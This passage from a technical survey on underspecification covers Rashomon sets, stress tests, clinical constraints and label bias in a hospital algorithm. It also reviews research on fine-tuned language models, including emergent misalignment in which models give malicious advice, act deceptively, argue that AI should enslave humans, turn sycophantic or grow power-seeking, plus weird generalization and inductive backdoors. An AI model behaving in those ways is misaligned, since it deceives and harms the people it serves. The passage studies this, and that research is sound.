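D'Amour and colleagues separate underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the predictor with the lowest risk on the training distribution has to use a misleading feature. They cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. A surgeon may have drawn the mark after noticing something the photograph does not show. The mark would then improve predictions on the training distribution, so ERM would favour predictors that use it, but it will be missing if the model is used before a doctor has examined the patient.

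Suppose the best predictor that uses the ink is 92% accurate and the best one without it is 85% accurate. Training with more data or new seeds will still produce a predictor that uses the ink, and avoiding it lowers measured accuracy by seven points. If a predictor could reach 92% from the photograph alone, it would tie with the one that used the ink. The failure would then be underspecification, and the designer could rule out the ink without losing measured accuracy.

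A practical test, then, is to remove the feature and retrain. In a preliminary experiment, the kidney model was just as accurate on held-out data without its time stamps, so they had not been necessary. Comparing copies trained with different random seeds gives a rougher indication. If fitting the data required the misleading feature, every copy should have the same defect, so large differences between copies are evidence against that explanation. Training on several distributions at once, which a later section covers, is aimed mainly at structural failures.

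### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Retraining finds only some of the tied predictors. Other researchers study the Rashomon set, which contains all the near-best predictors in a model class. The name comes from a comparison the statistician Leo Breiman made in 2001 to the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) formally defines the set as, essentially, all predictors in the class whose empirical risk is within some tolerance θ of the minimum.

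One measure of the Rashomon set's size is the Rashomon ratio, which *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) defines as the proportion of the model class that belongs to the set. For an infinite class, this proportion is undefined until someone chooses how to weight the predictors. The ratio is usually impractical to calculate for large classes, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rule of thumb: if very different algorithms, such as decision trees and neural networks, reach similar accuracy on a problem, the Rashomon set is probably large. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes large sets to noise, which pushes users towards simpler classes in which a larger share of the predictors look about equally good.

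Members of a Rashomon set may all make the same prediction for everybody in the data. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where they disagree about at least one person. They start from a baseline classifier with the lowest empirical risk and consider every competitor whose risk is within ε of the baseline's. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a single competitor replaced the baseline. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competitor.

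In their small example, 100 people fall into four equal groups according to two yes-or-no features, and the label is positive if exactly one feature is "yes". No linear threshold rule gets all four groups right. Each of the four best rules misclassifies a different group, so any two of them disagree about 50 people. Discrepancy is therefore 50%. Ambiguity is 100%, because for every person some equally good rule reverses the baseline's prediction. Linear rules can label the four groups in 14 ways, so if each way counts equally, the Rashomon ratio with no tolerance is 4/14, or about 29%.

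Accuracy limits discrepancy. When two classifiers give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. The number of disagreements therefore cannot exceed the errors of the two classifiers added together, which gives

discrepancy ≤ 2R_n(baseline) + ε

With an error rate of 25% and ε = 0, the limit is 50%, which the example reaches.

Marx and colleagues calculated both measures exactly for linear classifiers that predict whether defendants will reoffend, using a dataset compiled by the news organisation ProPublica. With ε at one percentage point, discrepancy was over 17% and ambiguity was 44%. The prediction for nearly half of these people therefore depended on a choice between models with almost the same accuracy. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the measures to predicted risks by counting a conflict whenever the risk changes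 by at least a set amount. If a system abstained on every conflicting case, its abstention rate would equal the ambiguity.

These measures cover only people in the data, so they can miss conflicts that stress tests are designed to reveal. The four fire alarms make no errors on their training distribution, so by the inequality above they cannot disagree there, and both measures are zero.

### Does accuracy carry over?

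Other evidence suggests that ordinary accuracy is a good guide to performance on new distributions. D'Amour and colleagues cite three studies from 2020 (Djolonga et al., Taori et al. and Hendrycks et al.) in which larger image models with more training data did better on a wide range of stress tests, closely in line with their gains in ordinary accuracy. The results of D'Amour and colleagues also fit this pattern. The table compares ResNet-50 with BiT, a larger network trained on some 300 million images before being fine-tuned on ImageNet. Each entry is the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

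| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

BiT is better on every test, by margins far larger than the differences between random seeds. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a good basis for choosing between these two networks.

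Among copies of the same network, ordinary accuracy is a much weaker guide to accuracy on other tests. The rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on ObjectNet was 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT. In a repeat of the BERT experiment, the correlation between accuracy on MNLI and on HANS was 0.07, though it reached about 0.4 between MNLI and a test with spelling errors. A study of genetic predictors of eye pressure fitted 1,000 linear models to data mainly from British people, and found a correlation of 0.135 between their performance on that population and on a different one.

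Low correlations are partly expected, because the copies have almost identical ordinary scores, which leaves little variation to correlate. A rough calculation from the table allows for this. Between ResNet-50 and BiT, each extra point on ImageNet goes with about 2.5 points on ObjectNet and 3.5 on pixelated pictures. At those rates, ResNet-50's variation of 0.1 points on ImageNet would produce a variation of roughly 0.3 points on ObjectNet and 0.4 on pixelated pictures. The actual variation on ObjectNet is 0.2 points, no more than predicted, but on pixelated pictures it is 2.4 points, about six times the prediction. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison suggests that underspecification affects accuracy much more under some kinds of change in the data than under others.

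Pretraining does not reduce the variation consistently. BiT varies less than ResNet-50 on pixelated pictures but more on altered contrast and ObjectNet. Pairs of BiT copies disagree less often about individual ObjectNet pictures, on 25% of them against 51% for ResNet-50. But all the BiT copies started from the same pretrained weights, so the comparison leaves out any variation from pretraining. When the researchers pretrained BERT five times from scratch, the pretraining seed also affected stress-test results after fine-tuning. Companies that fine-tune the same published model may therefore all inherit whichever of several equally accurate solutions its pretraining happened to reach, and their systems could agree on wrong answers.

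A larger pretrained model can be less stable than a smaller one. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Part of this variation came from the limited size of the test set, because copies with equal risk will get different numbers of test questions right by chance. With that part removed, the estimated standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08 points, so almost all of the smaller model's variation was chance, while most of the larger model's reflected real differences in risk. These figures concern ordinary accuracy on one task, and even the larger BERT, with 340 million parameters, is tiny by current standards.

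### Adapting without labels

A model can also adjust to a new distribution after deployment. Test-time adaptation updates some of its weights as new inputs arrive. These inputs have no labels, so a common method minimises the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are.

Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran one such method on badly blurred ImageNet pictures with five seeds. The final entropy was nearly the same in every run (0.241 to 0.249), but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy.

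The loss partly explains this. Entropy measures confidence, and a model that is certain every picture shows a cat has an entropy of zero. We can therefore infer much less about two models from equal entropy than from equal held-out accuracy. As a remedy, Shamsi and colleagues adapt several copies at once, push them apart during adaptation, and combine their predictions. They report gains of 1 to 4 percentage points over existing methods in difficult settings. This makes the outcome depend less on one seed, but it does not ensure that the combined predictor follows the intended rule. D'Amour and colleagues made the same point earlier about averaging tied predictors, some of which may be bad.

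### Adding what doctors expect

Experts who know something about the target can use that knowledge to choose among equally accurate predictors. Vallon, Overman and colleagues tried this in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), using the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Their model, a large collection of decision trees, predicted whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment. It had a 77% chance of ranking a random survivor above a random patient who had died. But its predicted survival sometimes rose with tumour stage, which doctors would not expect if everything else stayed the same.

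A survey of five clinicians and further discussion identified nine features, including age and tumour stage, for which an increase should never raise predicted survival. The researchers built these requirements into training. The new model still ranked patients correctly at a rate of 77%, and predicted survival no longer rose with any of the nine features.

They then compared constrained and unconstrained models on training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 random samples of each size. The constraints improved accuracy with 100 or 200 patients but made no difference to it with more. The average gap between the two models' predictions shrank as the training sets grew but levelled off above zero. Constraints that contradicted what the clinicians expected did lower accuracy, so accuracy still depended on which constraints were imposed.

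This measure of accuracy depends only on how a model ranks patients, so two models that rank patients identically may still predict quite different chances of survival for the same person. Vallon and colleagues also asked six clinicians to compare explanations of the two models' predictions for 216 patients, without saying how the models differed. The clinicians were more likely to pick the constrained model when the explanations differed more, but only one clinician reviewed each case, and the effect was modestly significant (p = 0.031). The experiment suggests that clinicians can recognise a model that matches their expectations, though it does not test whether those expectations are correct.

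### Interventions that separate the candidates

A staged case of smoke without heat could eliminate some of the fire alarms. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this kind of elimination into a procedure with a guarantee. The designer specifies which interventions are allowed, such as edits to an image, and limits their cost. The procedure stops when no allowed intervention distinguishes any two remaining candidates. If the true system was among the original candidates, every remaining candidate then agrees with it on all the allowed interventions.

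A learner that only observes cannot guarantee accurate predictions about interventions. Suppose two candidate models fit all the observations but disagree on 60% of the allowed interventions. Wherever they disagree, the learner's answer must differ from at least one of them, so its error rates against the two add up to at least 60%. If the true model is the one it matches less well, the learner is wrong on at least 30% of the interventions. More observations of the same kind do not lower this bound.

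Khanzadeh and colleagues demonstrate the problem with pictures of three handwritten digits in which each digit's ink colour always matches its size. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 of these pictures made no errors on held-out ones. When the researchers edited one digit so that its shape and colour no longer matched, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels in 26% of cases, the same rate at which colour-based labels differed from them.

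They then used the procedure to find out what individual networks were responding to, which took an average of 13.6 edits per picture. The certificates were correct whenever the candidates included an accurate description of the network. But some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate description relied on, and certificates about that unit could be wrong without any sign. Twenty more random edits exposed 69% of the wrong certificates.

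This audit recorded the network's output after each edit, so the result describes what the network computes. Using the same procedure to choose a predictor requires someone who can specify the right output for each new case.

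## Experiments on fine-tuned language models

The designer of a fire alarm with two sensors can list every input that the training data left out, but nobody can do this for a large language model, because it accepts any text as input. Fine-tuning often uses a small set of examples on a single subject, but the resulting model also answers questions on other subjects. Several recent experiments have measured how training on one subject changes answers on others.

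### What the fine-tuning loss covers

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A fine-tuning example consists of a prompt x and a desired response, a sequence of tokens y_1, …, y_T. The usual loss is log loss on the response, which engineers call cross-entropy:

loss = −[ ln p(y_1 | x) + ln p(y_2 | x, y_1) + … + ln p(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_(T−1)) ]

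If a model gives the three tokens of a short response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the average loss over the examples, so it is ERM with the desired responses as labels.

The loss is averaged only over prompts in the dataset. If these are all requests for Python code, two models that give the same probabilities after those prompts have the same loss, even if one answers medical questions carefully and the other recommends poison.

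Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, the smallest such addition has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million. This narrows the model class a great deal, but behaviour on prompts outside the fine-tuning data can still change.

### Insecure code

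Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. In one example from the dataset, reproduced in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the user asks for a function that fetches alerts from a web address. The code in the response checks whether the address belongs to the company, but the check also accepts an attacker's site whose name merely ends with the company's.

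In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the fine-tuned model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans. Betley, Tan and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

Later studies often reuse the same kind of test. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) ask a model eight harmless questions 50 times each. Another language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for values and above 50 for coherence, so gibberish does not count.

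As a control, Betley, Tan and colleagues changed the requests in the insecure-code dataset so that the user wanted flawed code for a harmless reason, such as a class on computer security. Training on this version did not produce the misalignment, so the flawed code alone cannot explain it. A helpful assistant would write flawed code for a teacher who asked for it, but not for a user who needed working software. Only the original dataset is therefore evidence that the assistant is not helpful.

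Other researchers have had less clear results. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mainly the largest. Dickson found that the educational version also raised misalignment above the original model's level, though by less than the plain version did. The harmless motive therefore seems to reduce the effect by an amount that varies between models.

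Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted online. Training on the most downvoted answers produced broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted answers produced a lesser degree of it. Part of the change may therefore come from narrow fine-tuning of any kind, which can weaken what a model learned in earlier safety training. A researcher who compared the model trained on downvoted answers only with the original model would attribute the whole change to the harmful content.

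*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) excludes test questions that share a subject with the training data. It notes that if a model was trained on insecure code, its response to a request for malware cannot show whether it is broadly misaligned, because the request is too close to the training task.

### Archaic bird names

Fine-tuning on harmless data can change a model broadly. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on three passes through 208 examples. Each prompt asked for a species of bird, and each response was a name used in the nineteenth century but not today.

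The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. It gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Two other narrow datasets had similar effects. Training on the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia made a model behave as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Training on food questions whose answers were all Israeli dishes led to partisan pro-Israel answers on politics.

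The paper explains the bird experiment in Bayesian terms. The model could behave as a modern assistant, as a nineteenth-century speaker on every subject, or as a nineteenth-century speaker only when the subject is birds. Suppose a modern assistant would give an archaic name one time in ten and a nineteenth-century speaker nine times in ten. The 208 examples then favour the nineteenth-century speaker over the modern assistant by 9²⁰⁸ to 1, or about 10¹⁹⁸ to 1. But the bird-only speaker gives these examples the same probability as the general one, so the data don't change the odds between those two.

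To explain the preference for the general speaker, Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1's earlier training data included many texts by nineteenth-century speakers, but none by people who sounded Victorian only when discussing birds. The network could therefore represent the general behaviour more easily, and a short run of LoRA on 208 examples probably added few new representations. They also cite work by Turner and colleagues on harmful medical advice, in which the narrow form of misalignment needed weights with a larger norm to fit the training data equally well. This is consistent with the tendency of gradient descent to end near its starting point.

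Betley, Cocola and colleagues acknowledge that they devised this explanation after seeing the results. They offer no general theory of which datasets will have such effects, and think one may be hard to find.

### Other routes to a low loss

Turner and colleagues produced the narrow form, which shows that models can fit harmful data without becoming broadly misaligned. Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training could produce such a model in a different way. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on risky financial advice with several learning schedules. A schedule sets the step size at each stage of training. In some runs the steps shrank smoothly, in others they returned to a large size partway through, and in others they grew and shrank repeatedly.

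The researchers then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. A large gap in alignment score would suggest that training had found a better-behaved solution. The table gives the largest gap on each set of questions, on scales from 0 to 100. "Aligned" measures agreement with human values, and "harmless" measures whether an answer contains anything harmful.

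| Questions | Number | Largest gap, aligned | Largest gap, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 24 | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary user questions | 24 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| Ordinary user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Harmfulness benchmark | 24 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| Harmfulness benchmark | 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The large gaps occur only with 24 questions. The largest gap among many pairs of runs tends to reflect chance differences, which are bigger when the test is small. With 200 or more questions, no run was clearly better aligned than another at a higher loss.

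The runs that learned the bad advice best tended to be the most misaligned on other questions. On the 320 questions from the harmfulness benchmark, the correlation between training loss and the aligned score was 0.84. A designer who stopped training early would get a better-behaved model, but only because the model had learned less of the data.

These results cover one model and one dataset. The training curves also ended up very similar, so the schedules may not have led to many different solutions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce misalignment. Their experiment is evidence that schedules like these don't avoid the problem, but they did not search directly for a narrow solution.

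### Response length and format

Changing the data had a larger effect. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Training on risky advice made the model misaligned, as in earlier studies. About 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on risky advice no longer had much effect.

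The apparent recovery was mostly an artefact of length, because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and a realigned model could become misaligned again. Cross-entropy does not separate the advice in a response from its length, so a model that fits the data learns both.

Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work suggested. Their evidence on length undermines the claim that a few good examples give lasting protection, but it supports a narrower conclusion than theirs because the model had become misaligned before the longer answers entered training. This narrower conclusion is also compatible with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who kept the data fixed and varied the schedule.

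Li and colleagues found that the format of the training data affects misalignment. They took datasets of bad medical advice and of unpopular tastes, and rewrote the conversations as code. In one original item, the user asks what kind of music the assistant likes, and the assistant answers "out-of-tune recorder solos". In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns a favourite kind of music, and the function returns the same words. Changes of format like this reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. The test questions were ordinary conversation, so the code version resembled them less than the original did, even though its content was the same.

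### Forecasting the effects

If similarity between training and test prompts matters, the damage may be predictable before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues ran 822 prompts from real users through the original model and recorded its internal activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text. They measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

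This overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise. They reported the best-performing layer of each network, though many other layers showed the same pattern. They also kept only prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, forecast one rate of bad behaviour from another. Suppose a model trained on bad medical advice gives unsafe answers to a share p of medical questions and a share q of do-it-yourself questions. They found that

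Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, for example, a medical rate of 50% would go with a do-it-yourself rate of 31%, and a medical rate of 84% with one of 54%.

The experiments covered five models from four families and two kinds of behaviour, unsafe advice and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For all 14 pairs of subjects in the main analysis, a single line explained at least 90% of the variation across models and training settings. In a harder test, a line fitted to four models and used to predict the fifth explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice.

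Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved a model along the same line, as Zhang and colleagues found for schedules. Such settings therefore reduce harm elsewhere mainly by reducing what the model learns. Restricting training to the last three layers, however, changed the line for unsafe advice. The slope β was lower in all ten pairs of subjects than with training the first three layers, so a model could learn the training behaviour well while less of it spread to other subjects. The same restriction made little difference to sycophancy, which spread to other subjects almost completely in either case.

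These forecasts need a line for each pair of subjects, fitted to results from earlier models tested on both. They also need the new model's rate of bad behaviour on the training subject, which researchers can measure only after training. The method can reduce testing in areas that researchers already know to check, but it would not have prompted anyone to test a model trained on bird names with questions about the telegraph.

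A broader study, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026), makes the forecasting problem look harder. The researchers trained three models to show each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or spitefulness, and measured how all the other traits changed. For supervised fine-tuning, they used 50 demonstrations of each trait. The best predictor of the side effects in one model was the effect of the same fine-tuning on the other two, with a rank correlation of 0.71. The changes produced by instructing a model to show the trait, without training it, gave a correlation of 0.58. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model from Anthropic, reached only about 0.35, although it could read the definitions of the tests.

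Some side effects would be hard to guess. Training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training a model to claim to be sentient often made it more power-seeking. On average, non-target traits changed about a quarter as much as the target trait. The training data have fairly consistent effects across these models, but neither people nor programs can yet predict those effects well by reading the data.

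### Changing the objective

Hunter and colleagues also trained the same traits by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and training reinforces those that a judge scores highly. The side effects had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with those of supervised fine-tuning. The two methods differed in both their responses and their objectives, so this comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the difference in side effects.

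In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would make Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, less sycophantic. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each method had about half an hour of training on one processor. On each benchmark, a method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A method that raised the result from 0.40 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect, would score 25%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the method's scores on several benchmarks.

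The researchers ran the search four times with different restrictions. Two runs allowed only supervised fine-tuning, one on unaltered public data and the other on data that the agents could construct freely. Another run added a KL term to the free-data version, and the last allowed any method. For each run, the table gives the best overall result, in per cent, and the best method's results on two of the benchmarks.

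| Allowed | Overall | Feedback | Social sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data | 6.0 | 41.0 | 1.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, free data | 4.5 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with KL term, free data | 18.7 | 61.9 | 12.9 |
| Any method | 26.4 | 67.7 | 33.3 |

The KL divergence, KL(q, p), is the extra expected log loss from predicting p when the true probabilities are q. Here q comes from a frozen copy of the original model and p from the model in training. Adding this term to the loss can keep the two models close on ordinary prompts, where the narrow training examples leave behaviour unconstrained. The term can also be used to make the model's answers under pressure from a user match the frozen copy's answers without that pressure.

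Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective matters more than the data in this case. Adding the KL term recovered about two thirds of the difference between free-data fine-tuning and the unrestricted run. Most of the unrestricted methods also used activation steering, which directly changes a network's internal activations. They typically used it to make a less sycophantic copy of the model for the original to imitate.

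The geometric mean makes the contrast look larger, because it is low whenever any one benchmark score is low. On the two benchmarks in the table, adding the KL term to free-data fine-tuning raises the geometric mean more than fourfold, from 6.4 to 28.3, but only about doubles the ordinary average, from 19.1 to 37.4. Supervised fine-tuning considerably reduced one form of sycophancy but hardly affected the other.

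Even with "free data", the agents could not use responses from a stronger model, and better demonstrations might have closed more of the gap. Data and objective are also less distinct than the experiment suggests. When p is fine-tuned on responses sampled from q, the expected cross-entropy is KL(q, p) plus a quantity that does not depend on p. With enough sampled responses, supervised fine-tuning is therefore minimised by the same p as a KL term of this form. The KL term has a practical advantage because it uses q's probability for every possible token at each position, while a sampled response supplies only one token, and this could matter a great deal in half an hour of training.

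The comparison covers one failure in one small model, with a single run for each restriction. Chen and colleagues treat the ablation as a case study and did not check these four results on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised. The difference between 4.5% and 6.0% could easily be due to chance. The jump to 18.7% is better evidence that changing the objective can help when searching for better data does not, at least within a fixed training budget.

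### What earlier training contributes

The 208 bird names contain no information about the telegraph or the number of American states. The model must have learned to associate these facts with archaic bird names during earlier training. Fine-tuning made it use that association, which a network with random initial weights would not have had.

Other evidence for the role of earlier training is weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models' harmlessness scores with those of the pretrained model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. On the two larger sets of questions, the correlation averaged about 0.3, so the pretrained model's scores account for only about 9% of the variation. Activations from before the narrow fine-tuning predicted more, between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores after it. Different datasets produce different patterns of misalignment, so the starting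 model does not fully determine the pattern.

Researchers disagree about what the starting model contributes. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work in which models trained on different harmful datasets developed a similar internal representation of misalignment. On that account, the broad solution is more stable than a narrow one and has a lower loss. If its loss is lower, the data favour it, so the two solutions are not exactly tied.

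Li and colleagues found that the internal directions associated with misalignment were similar only between datasets with similar formats. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical directions, but the similarity between those for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. These results count against the idea that every harmful dataset activates the same evil character the model had already learned, though the model may have learned several harmful patterns before fine-tuning.

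In these experiments, the fine-tuning data rule out the old behaviour on the training prompts, but earlier training strongly affects which of the remaining behaviours the model adopts on other prompts. Changing the objective or which layers are trained can alter this behaviour, but changing the learning schedule has had little effect. A direct test of the effect of earlier training would vary the pretraining text and keep the fine-tuning data fixed. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar study by Tice and colleagues, which found that discussion of AI in the pretraining text still affected how aligned a model was after later training.

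## Deployed systems whose label stood in for something else

In the last two sections, models behaved unexpectedly on inputs missing from their training data. A predictor can also fail on inputs like those in its training set if the label records something other than what the designer wants to know.

### A label as a measurement

Write h for the quantity of interest and y for the label, both on the same scale. The error that matters has two parts:

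f(x) − h = [f(x) − y] + [y − h]

ERM can reduce only the first bracket, because the second doesn't contain f. Suppose patients in two groups each need care worth $10,000 a year. Those in the first group get all of it, while those in the second struggle to reach a clinic and get $8,000 worth. A model that predicts spending perfectly returns $10,000 for each patient in the first group and $8,000 for each in the second. If the hospital offers extra help to everyone whose predicted spending is above $9,000, the second group gets none.

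Some gaps between y and h do little harm. Under squared loss, for example, a clerk's random typing errors average out with enough data. The $2,000 gap does not average out, because it affects the same group every time. It also does not show up in a test score, because the test compares predictions with y too.

Anyone who uses a label is therefore assuming that it measures the quantity they care about. Social scientists use the word "construct" for a quantity, such as medical need or satisfaction, that no instrument measures directly. A measure has construct validity if it tracks its construct. The evidence for this has to come from outside the label, for example from a second measure of the same construct. It also has to cover each group the decision affects, since a high overall correlation can hide a gap like the one above.

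Target specification bias is one name for a mismatch between the label and the quantity a decision requires. That quantity is often hypothetical. A hospital deciding whom to help would like to know how each patient would fare with and without help, but nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person.

### Health-care costs as a label for medical need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial system that American hospitals use to choose patients for care management programmes, which provide extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. The full title of an earlier conference version, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), gives a figure of 70 million for this system.

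Outside researchers can seldom study such systems because companies keep the training data and the objective private. Obermeyer and colleagues avoided this problem by working with a large academic hospital that used the system. They had its inputs, its risk scores and the label it predicted, and they linked these to the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis.

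The system used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict their total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have almost the same costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. A count of conditions is an imperfect measure of health, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings depend less on what a doctor writes down, and they also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

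The label explains this, because a model that predicts costs accurately has to reproduce the difference in cost between Black and white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other barriers to care, including transport, work, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

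To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally healthy. This raised the share of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. The middle columns give the percentage of all held-out patients' costs or conditions that these patients account for. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

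| Label used in training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5 | 18.7 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1 | 18.2 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group the model selected. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the accuracy of the three models as similar. This slightly overstates the similarity, because the group selected by the chronic-conditions model accounts for about a quarter less of total costs than the group selected by the total-costs model. Each model is the best of the three at finding the outcome it was trained on, so accuracy can't determine which label to use until someone decides which outcome matters.

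The 26.7% is well below the 46.5% in the simulation, which used patients' actual health in the year in question. That information isn't available to any model when it makes its prediction.

There was a case for using cost as the label, because care management programmes exist partly to save money and insurance claims record costs precisely. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and increase spending on things like primary care. Even a perfect measure of need would not directly measure benefit, and the hospital wants to find the patients who will benefit most. It assumes that these are the patients with the greatest need, which the study did not test.

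Doctors had the final say on enrolment but hardly changed the share of Black patients. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from random enrolment within each band of risk scores. Obermeyer and colleagues say that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83).

### After the study

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own records and confirmed the result. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The company and the researchers then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Because little else had changed, the drop is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity. It is weaker evidence that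 the new label measures need well, since the test counted chronic conditions and the new label included a measure of health.

Obermeyer and colleagues said they would keep working with the company, unpaid, to improve its product. Other researchers have since built checks on the choice of label into their methods. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* lists "label bias" first and includes a check on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a statistical method called AEquity to the same three labels and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients is enough to identify the least biased one. This could make checks much easier, but the method can only compare labels that have already been recorded. Checks were still far from routine in 2024, when *Evaluating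 Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* noted that the field had no agreed quantitative method for assessing deployed models.

### Engagement as a label for what users want

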